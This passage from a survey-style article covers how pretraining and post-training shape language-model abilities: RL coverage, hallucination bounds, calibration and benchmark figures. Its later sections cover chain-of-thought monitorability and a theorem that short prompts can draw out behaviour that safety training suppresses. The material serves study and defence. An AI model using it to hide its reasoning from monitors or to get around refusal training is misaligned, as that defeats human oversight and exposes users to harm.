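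Their other results fit this reading. SFT on about 23 different solutions per problem gave higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning, so training on varied good solutions can widen the range of problems a model can solve more than training on its own attempts. Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning, but making the model four times as large did not.

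### Which claims hold in which settings

The evidence suggests that short runs of RLVR on standard problems mostly make existing solutions reliable in models that have already seen a lot of mathematics or code. Yue's results hold across several model families, algorithms and tasks, and Zhao's controlled mixtures show where the amplified behaviour comes from. It is less certain that RLVR makes models worse at large k. In Yue's runs, the decline was small at first and grew with more passes over the same problems.

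Longer training does not always have that effect. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning raised success at large k as well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear in their own experiments, but they cite *ProRL* as a case where continued training on challenging problems seems to have produced some. The variety and difficulty of the problems may therefore matter more than the number of training steps, but confirming this would require an experiment that varies the problems and the number of steps separately.

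Experiments on combining skills contradict the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yuan's model learned a general way of combining functions and applied it to functions and tasks that were not part of its reinforcement learning. This skill was new in practice, though built from parts learned in earlier training. Learning it also depended on some early successes. Without them, as in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress. Qu therefore argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or makes existing ones reliable depends on the base model's state before post-training.

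All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the clearest evidence for new skills comes from artificial tasks. To find out whether o3's large lead over GPT-4o came from eliciting existing abilities or creating new ones, researchers would need to sample o3's base model many times on the problems that only o3 solves and check the reasoning behind any correct answers.

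## What must a base model have for post-training to succeed?

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes, so the base model must give good answers enough probability for some to appear during training. Pretraining loss doesn't directly measure that probability. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) defines a quantity that does, called coverage, and proves that next-token prediction tends to improve it.

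### Two models with the same loss

Suppose a test has ten problems, each with one correct answer. Model A assigns a probability of 1% to every correct answer. Model B assigns 100% to the correct answer on five problems and 0.01% on the other five. A's loss is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, on every answer. B's loss is zero on five answers and ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, on the other five, so its average is also 4.6 nats.

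| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Average pass@1 | 1% | 50% |
| Average pass@1,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |

A is the better starting point for reinforcement learning, even though B does far better on a single attempt. With groups of 16 attempts, A soon produces successes that training can reward on all ten of its problems, while only about 0.16% of B's groups on its five hard problems contain a success.

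Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

where x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the true distribution π of the pretraining data, and π̂(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to y. The profile is the share of real answers that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so a lower value is better. N stands for the number of samples one can afford. In the example, the data always contain the correct answer, so π is 1. At N = 1,000, the profile is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. At N = 50, it is 1 for A and still 0.5 for B, so the better model depends on the sampling budget.

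The logarithm of the ratio π/π̂ is the extra loss on one answer. KL divergence is the average extra loss, while the coverage profile is the share of answers whose extra loss is at least ln N. A moderate error on every problem can give the same KL divergence as a huge error on half of them.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. With about N samples, the success rate is lower than a good reference solver's by roughly the coverage profile measured against that solver. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. The pretraining data must also contain good answers to the task, because even a model that matched its data perfectly would fail at a task missing from that data.

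### What next-token prediction guarantees

A low loss does guarantee good coverage, but only weakly:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

The divergence is measured over a whole answer, so it usually grows with the answer's length. If a model's reducible loss is 0.05 nats per token, the divergence on a 1,000-token answer is 50 nats, and the bound is uninformative until N exceeds about 10²². Real models can do much better than the bound suggests. When Chen and colleagues trained small models on a graph reasoning task, the divergence rose in proportion to answer length, while coverage stayed about the same. In some runs, coverage also got worse late in training even as the divergence kept falling.

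Their main theorem explains why coverage can be good even when the divergence is large. It gives an upper bound on the coverage profile of the model that best fits n training examples. The bound shrinks as n grows and does not explicitly depend on the length of the answers. Part of it also shrinks as N grows, so a model needs fewer examples to learn not to make answers a million times too unlikely than to learn not to make them ten times too unlikely.

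The proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. If a candidate model makes a training answer N times too unlikely, its loss on that answer is at least ln N nats higher than the true distribution's. If it does this to many training answers, the true distribution fits the data better, so the candidate can't be the best fit.

Events missing from the training data need a separate argument. Suppose an event appears in one document in 10,000, and a model trains on 1,000 documents. There is a 90% chance that none of them contains the event. If none does, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives the event a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But the error affects only one document in 10,000, so it adds only 0.0001 to the coverage profile.

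The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution and that training finds the best fit. Chen and colleagues also studied a simplified linear model trained in small steps, as real networks are. In that model, coverage could get worse as answers got longer, but rescaling each update by its size removed the problem. Nobody can calculate the coverage profile for ordinary text because the true probabilities are unknown, so researchers tend to use pass@k at a large k as a rough substitute.

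### Complete solutions and component skills

A model that never solves a problem might still know how to do every step. Qu therefore proposes two measurements of a base model. Full-solution support is pass@k at the largest k that researchers can afford. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model carries out each step when researchers give it the correct intermediate result and tell it which operation to do next. The least reliable step sets the score. Together, the two measurements suggest what kind of training a model needs:

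| Regime | Complete solutions | Individual steps | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Appear in samples | Reliable | Reinforcement learning on final answers |
| Composition-limited | Very rare or absent | Reliable | Worked combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare or absent | At least one unreliable | Mid-training or SFT on the missing skill |

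If a model solves whole problems but fails tests of the individual steps, Qu would first suspect the tests. The model may be using a different method, or it may have memorised the answers.

Qu tried this out with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem combines two to four operations and includes both F and G. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The table shows pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning on 150 held-out problems:

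| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

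After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly. Yet none of them solved any held-out problems in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning left both Qwen models at zero. After training on just 100 worked examples combining F and G, the models solved some problems before reinforcement learning, which gave it correct answers to reinforce. For Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 and increased pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so the model could solve more problems within 64 attempts.

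Gemma's result fits the idea that reinforcement learning needs at least a few successes, although Gemma seems to be an exception because it improved after separate training alone. According to its training logs, before reinforcement learning it solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, so its success rate could have been as low as about one in 20,000. The held-out test used only 9,600 attempts and would more likely than not miss a success rate that low. A test on a modest number of samples can therefore wrongly predict failure.

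It is less clear what measuring individual steps adds. For models that had learned G separately, 100 combinations were enough to produce some complete solutions, while the same 100 did not help models that knew only F. But full-solution support already reflected this difference before reinforcement learning began, and Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything more. Testing a step in isolation can also evidently miss a skill that the model has, since models that saw G only within 300 combinations scored close to zero on G alone, even though they used it correctly in some complete solutions.

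### Problems just beyond the base model's reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all three stages of training. They generated arithmetic word problems that each require a known number of operations, and pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of problems requiring 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

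They then ran reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty. On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of how difficult the training problems were. On longer test problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model usually failed but sometimes solved, consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. This partly reconciles Yue's results on familiar mathematics with Yuan's on new combinations of functions, since Yue's models had little left to learn, unlike Yuan's. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves in many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

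Zhang and colleagues next varied the story settings in the pretraining data, since the same arithmetic can appear in a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models on problems of every difficulty in one setting, plus varying amounts of the simplest, two-operation problems in a second setting. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model failed to transfer its skills to it. At 1%, the model succeeded in that setting even on problems with 20 operations. A small share of simple problems was therefore enough for reinforcement learning to build on, although 1% of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million tokens.

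Mid-training can also supply what a base model lacks. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to write several attempts at each problem. They estimate that six attempts of 2,048 tokens each use as much compute as mid-training on about 20,000 tokens. On problems of the length used in training, pass@1 was highest when 80% of the compute went to mid-training. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, it was better to use 80% for reinforcement learning. A combination of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these harder problems.

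These very small models were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the exact proportions probably won't carry over to large models. But as in Qu's experiments, reinforcement learning added a great deal when success was rare and nothing when success never appeared.

### Habits of checking and backtracking

Two base models can have similar scores and respond differently to reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same training on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

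Before post-training, Qwen checked its results, backtracked when an approach wasn't working, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama, which rarely did any of these. A much larger Llama with 70 billion parameters did most of them more often than the smaller one but still seldom backtracked, so size alone wasn't enough to make backtracking common.

To find out whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when all the worked examples ended in wrong answers, so the examples can't have helped by teaching it correct solutions. With examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens, Llama reached only about 30–35%, so extra length doesn't explain the improvement either. When the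 examples contained all four habits, checking and backtracking, which helped on Countdown, became more common during reinforcement learning, while the other two faded.

These examples all came from Countdown, so the team also tried more general text. They selected one set of mathematical web pages that contained the four habits and another that contained almost none, and used a larger Qwen model to rewrite both sets as questions, reasoning and answers. They then continued pretraining Llama on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other. Llama's later gains from reinforcement learning were comparable to Qwen's after training on the set with the habits, but limited after training on the other set. The same Qwen model rewrote both sets, so its writing style can't explain the difference.

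The team tested the result only on Countdown, which consists almost entirely of trying combinations and discarding failures. Checking and backtracking may matter less in writing or in questions that depend mainly on knowledge. On Countdown, though, the experiments show that a small amount of text can make a base model much more trainable without first making it much more accurate.

### Skills that are hard to add later

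Other evidence suggests that some skills can't be added with so little training. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, summarises an earlier study from the same series, in which a model pretrained only on error-free mathematical solutions had not learned to correct its mistakes. Fine-tuning a small number of extra weights did not teach it this. Fine-tuning the whole network worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining, which amounts to pretraining again.

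This seems to conflict with Gandhi's result, where 8.3 million tokens were enough to encourage backtracking. A likely explanation is that Llama had already seen some backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues found a little of it in mathematical web pages, whereas the error-free solutions contained none. There is a similar difference in Zhang's experiment between a setting the model had barely seen and one that made up 1% of its pretraining. So how much training it takes to add a skill later may depend on whether pretraining left any trace of it.

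Allen-Zhu's new experiments show how much ordinary pretraining can leave out. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of high-quality web text, then tested them with questions about people's birth years. When the prompt stated a person's birth year directly, every model answered correctly at least 99% of the time. In a slightly harder version, the prompt gave the birth years of three people and stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group.

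Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%, and almost every model scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples from early in pretraining. The experiments support the claim that the skill is missing, but they cover only base models, so they don't show how hard it would be to add the skill afterwards.

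A model that could write down the connecting fact first could probably answer the question easily, since it would only have to look up one stated fact at a time. These models can't combine the two facts without writing anything. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A stronger base model therefore needs less writing to solve the same problem, whereas the reinforcement learning that set o3 apart from GPT-4o improved o3's written reasoning.

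The finding matters for safety because developers read a model's written reasoning to check for deception or forbidden plans. A model that can solve hard problems without writing out the steps gives them less to read. Инк, a Russian business news site, reports that OpenAI studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that they increasingly have this ability. It also reports that design choices, training methods and efforts to save compute made the models' reasoning less transparent, so better pretraining isn't the only cause. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

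### When a better starting point gives a worse result

Developers often do SFT before reinforcement learning and continue with the highest-scoring SFT model. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using seven mathematics benchmarks. The best model after SFT was often not the best after reinforcement learning.

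Repeating the same data was one cause. When Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct was trained on the same SFT examples up to four times, its SFT score kept rising, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two passes. For Qwen3-4B, SFT raised the score well above the base model's, yet more passes led to worse final results. Training on only the shortest examples also raised SFT scores quickly, because these examples were easy to learn and close to what the model already wrote, but the final scores were significantly lower than with randomly chosen examples.

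Kang and colleagues then looked for a better way to predict the outcome. They compared the SFT score with pass@64 and with the loss on reasoning examples held out from SFT. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the final result, where 1 means that the prediction put all the models in the right order:

| What differed between models | Starting model | SFT score | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
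|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The SFT score is still a fair guide, but pass@64 is much better. The example of models A and B suggests why, since a model can score well on the first attempt and still almost never solve some problems. Held-out loss also did well, so loss can predict the results of post-training when researchers measure it on text close to the task and compare models trained on the same data. Held-out loss did not help researchers choose between different sets of examples, because the sets differ in difficulty. These results all concern mathematics and GRPO, and the starting models in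 the table had already been through some post-training.

More pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared training checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving as its training data grew to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning on a set of dialogues, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on reasoning and general knowledge, scoring about the same as a checkpoint with half as much training.

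Springer and colleagues attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. They pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had the same effect. Past a certain point, the extra damage outweighed the gains from extra pretraining. Smaller updates reduce the damage but also limit how much the model can learn from fine-tuning.

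The OLMo checkpoints being compared came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so they differed in more than the amount of data. In these smaller experiments, every model finished its own full learning-rate schedule, and the effect remained.

How much this matters for larger models is uncertain. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens, but the model may not have trained for long enough to show the effect. At 2.3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had trained on roughly 2,300 tokens per parameter, and a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio. They also didn't test reinforcement learning.

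## Why do models state falsehoods, and how much of this can post-training change?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The model hadn't learned the date, which depends mostly on pretraining, and it answered anyway, which post-training could have changed. Post-training barely affected GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams, so testing factual recall is a good way to separate what a model knows from what it does when it doesn't know.

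### Birthdays missing from the training text

Suppose a collection of text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different obscure person's. Birthdays that appear only once make up 20% of the statements. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical result, takes this share as the chance that the next statement from the same source gives a birthday missing from the collection. The estimate is rough with ten statements but accurate with millions.

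A model that predicts such text well must assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It cannot determine which dates are right, so each one it writes has a 1 in 365 chance of being true. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements, even though every statement in the training text was true.

The model could avoid this by repeating only the birthdays it has seen, but then it would predict new text badly. If it gave unseen birthdays 5% of its probability instead of 20%, its loss would rise by

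0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.95) ≈ 0.14 nats per statement

Pretraining pushes the model away from that solution. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever the total probability a model gives to its more likely statements differs from how often those statements actually occur, simply rescaling its probabilities would lower the loss.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a theorem. For a model trained on n documents, with a probability of at least 99%,

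falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in real text. In a calibrated model, facts it writes one time in a thousand also occur, on average, one time in a thousand in the source. The last two terms are tiny when the collection is large and possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

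Kalai and colleagues later added questions and the option of answering "I don't know":

error rate ≥ s − 2/F − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, F is the number of wrong answers to each question, and δ is the miscalibration. With 100 million examples, s = 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% for a calibrated model. They also prove that some calibrated model would have an error rate no higher than about 20%, so the bound is nearly as strong as possible. The facts seen once are used only to estimate how much the model never saw, and need not be the ones it gets wrong.

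The newer proof relates a model's error rate when writing statements to its error rate when judging them. Suppose half the statements in a test are true birthdays and half are random false ones, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that date a probability above 1/364. For a person absent from its training data, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, so it rejects them all, including the true one. If statements about such people make up 20% of the true half, it misjudges 10% of the test. Under the theorem, a calibrated model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging, so the lower bound here is again about 20%.

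### Which falsehoods the bound covers

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, contain no errors and state at most one fact each. Real text breaks all these assumptions, mostly in ways that should make models state more falsehoods. Their most important assumption is that the facts follow no pattern, so that after training, every candidate fact missing from the training documents is equally likely to be true.

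The bound doesn't account for many of the falsehoods models state. Arithmetic follows rules, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. A published article usually appears in many places, such as indexes and its authors' web pages, so the bound doesn't explain why models invent references, though limited capacity might. The bound applies better to arbitrary facts such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all posts about lunches report something that appears only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. More training text may not help much, because in many kinds of data the share of items that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

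As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the 2023 theorem counts a statement as a "fact" if the source of the documents could produce it, whether or not it is true. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks would count as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala say that separating truth from the source would take more notation but give the same results. Experiments support the general relationship better than the exact formula. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the rate of falsehoods depends on the share of facts seen once and on miscalibration, but that the coefficients vary a good deal with the model and the data.

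Post-training can remove some errors that have other causes. Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted one. Preference training also reduces how often models repeat misconceptions that are common in their training text.

### Why this is not the floor of the loss

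If the training text contained no errors, a model could reach the floor of the loss, which is the entropy of the text, without stating any falsehoods. It would write only true birthdays, even though it couldn't predict whose birthday comes next. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would also make no errors, but its loss would be very high.

A model's loss on a birthday it hasn't seen is about ln 365 = 5.9 nats. This loss is reducible because training on more documents about the same person would remove it. The error bound therefore describes a model trained on limited text, while the floor is the loss that remains with unlimited text. Lowering the loss can reduce falsehoods by teaching the model more facts, but a fitted value of E doesn't predict how many falsehoods the model will state.

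Developers can also supply a missing fact when the model needs it, and Kalai and Vempala see their result as a reason to let models consult a database. Developers still have to decide what the model should do when a search finds nothing.

### When it pays to answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods are unavoidable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that has a list of known answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. The lower bound on falsehoods applies to models that are calibrated in a sense that requires them to write unseen facts as often as real text does. A post-trained model can escape the bound by giving up this kind of calibration.

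Most tests discourage models from admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. RLVR creates the same incentive if it gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

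p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. The same model should answer under a more lenient rule:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
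|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting four right. The guesser scores higher on accuracy alone, 64 to 60, but lower if each error loses a point, 28 to 60.

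At least one widely used ranking now penalises guessing. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave accuracy on its factual benchmark a 10% weight in its main index and avoidance of hallucination a 5% weight. If the avoidance score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the cautious model in the example would earn 11 index points and the guesser 6.4. But the benchmark's penalty is fixed, and a wrong answer can do more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz. Stating the confidence threshold for answering in the prompt would let one model behave well in both settings, if its confidence is accurate.

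### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration is in the 2023 GPT-4 report. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. After reinforcement learning, the gap was 7.4 points. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory that post-training reduces falsehoods but worsens calibration. The support is indirect, because the models chose among four options rather than generating facts.

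Rewarding correct answers can produce this effect without changing a model's knowledge. Suppose that on a certain kind of four-option question, a base model gives the options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and that these match how often each is right. Over many such questions, the options' average rewards are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2, the formula for reward tilting multiplies the top option's probability by e^3 and the next one's by e^1. After rescaling, the top option has a probability of 93%, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

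The model's accuracy on a single sample rises from 42% to 57%, so the training has made it both more reliable and overconfident. A weaker penalty would push the top option's probability even closer to 100%, which fits the more recent *CARE-RFT* result that dropping the penalty worsened calibration.

A model that is overconfident in this way may still have information about its uncertainty. If it is still more confident on questions where the base model was 90% sure than on those where the base model was 60% sure, a simple correction can restore the calibration. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is accurate, and that inconsistent answers can reveal a falsehood. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, that was a good sign that it didn't know the answer. Post-training can teach a model to act on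 such signs, but it can't recover a date that the model never learned.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. In the autumn of 2026, leading models differed enormously. The figures for Claude and Gemini come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

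| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 58% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% | 48% | about 2% | 46 |

The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The shares of wrong answers and Claude's share of right answers are calculated from the other columns. Claude Opus 5.5 recalls the most of the three models with full figures, but Carbon has the best net score. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Argon would lead with 29, ahead of Carbon with 16 and Claude with −91. Claude might well decline more questions if the prompt stated this penalty, so the recalculated scores reflect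 the models' default behaviour rather than the best they could do.

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. About one in five of Claude Opus 5.5's answers was wrong, leaving out partial answers. The rate also doesn't measure calibration. A model that was 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but if it answered every question, its hallucination rate would be 100%.

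Comparisons between successive models suggest that how often a model guesses can change separately from how much it knows. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 55% and 56% in Artificial Analysis' results. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 points. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed GPT-5.5's 14-point gain in net score over GPT-5.4 largely to greater knowledge, with only a modest improvement in hallucination.

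Post-training is the most likely cause of the change in Gemini, because a model that recalls about as much as before but guesses far less has probably learned a different rule for when to answer. But Google may also have changed the base model or how long the model reasons. Differences between companies' models are even harder to attribute, because Claude, GPT and Gemini have different pretraining data, sizes and reasoning budgets, and the benchmark tests only the finished products.

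Accuracy in these figures counts only the answers a model gives, so it mixes how many facts the model learned with how often it declines to answer. Argon's 48% may be lower than Carbon's 58% because Argon learned fewer facts, or because it declined questions it would have answered correctly. Requiring both models to answer every question would help distinguish these explanations. To measure the effect of post-training itself, researchers would have to apply several post-training recipes to one base model and compare the results on the same questions, with and without the option to decline.

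## Do behaviours that post-training suppresses remain in the model?

A model that declines to answer a question may still be able to answer it correctly. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses may still be able to comply.

The formula for reward with a KL penalty predicts that suppressed behaviours can remain in the model. Suppose a base model complies with a certain harmful request half the time, and training gives complying a reward of −1 and refusing a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the odds of complying fall by a factor of about 22,000. A service that received this request a million times a day would still comply about 45 times a day. A smaller β lowers the probability further, but it stays above zero as long as β is positive and the rewards are finite. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so a behaviour that has become rare after one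 prompt may still be common after another.

### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this concern into a theorem. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part, P₋, before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. If the prompt resembles text from P₋, each sentence adds d nats of evidence for P₋ on average. After n sentences, the odds of P₋ have grown by a factor of about e^(nd), however small they were at the start.

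The theorem needs α to be above zero, and d to stay above some minimum as the text gets longer. It also assumes that P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score of at most γ on a scale from −1 to 1, where γ is negative. Some prompt of this many sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε:

(1/d) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and d is between 5 and 20. If α is two in a billion, d is 5 and ε is 0.01, about five sentences are enough. Drawing 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one raises this number by only ln(1,000)/5, or about 1.4 sentences.

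The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so even if α were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the formula would give 47 sentences. This weakens the objection that a nonzero probability means little, which Li and Liu make about capabilities. A stronger objection is that the theorem's other assumptions may fail. A real model may have no part that behaves badly after every prompt, and training may teach it to treat a suspicious prompt as a reason to refuse. Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how well real models fit the mixture to future work. The theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights, so it doesn't rule out protection from separate filters or from methods that adjust the model's internal activity while it runs.

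Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 13B Chat as a stand-in for P₋, because nobody can extract the real one. The original chat model's behaviour changed after roughly three sentences, as the fitted formula predicted, and a standard safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They estimated that d was about five times as large for the chat model as for its base model. They conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. If this training lowered α from 1% to two in a billion while raising d from 1 to 5, the length needed for even odds would fall only from 4.6 sentences to 4.

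*Mission Impossible* (2024) offers another statistical theory of such failures, which also starts from harmful text in the pretraining data.

### A thin layer over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for suppressed abilities inside small networks. In one experiment, they pretrained a network to count letters, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. Every fine-tuning example had one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. With a low learning rate, it learned a small adjustment like this, which the paper calls a wrapper. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back the original ability to count a's. Higher learning rates changed the network more deeply, especially when the data didn't offer this shortcut.

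Jain and colleagues also trained models to write short stories for children, then fine-tuned them not to include plot twists. Finally, they trained them to write twists again, alongside a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, using the strongest of three suppression methods:

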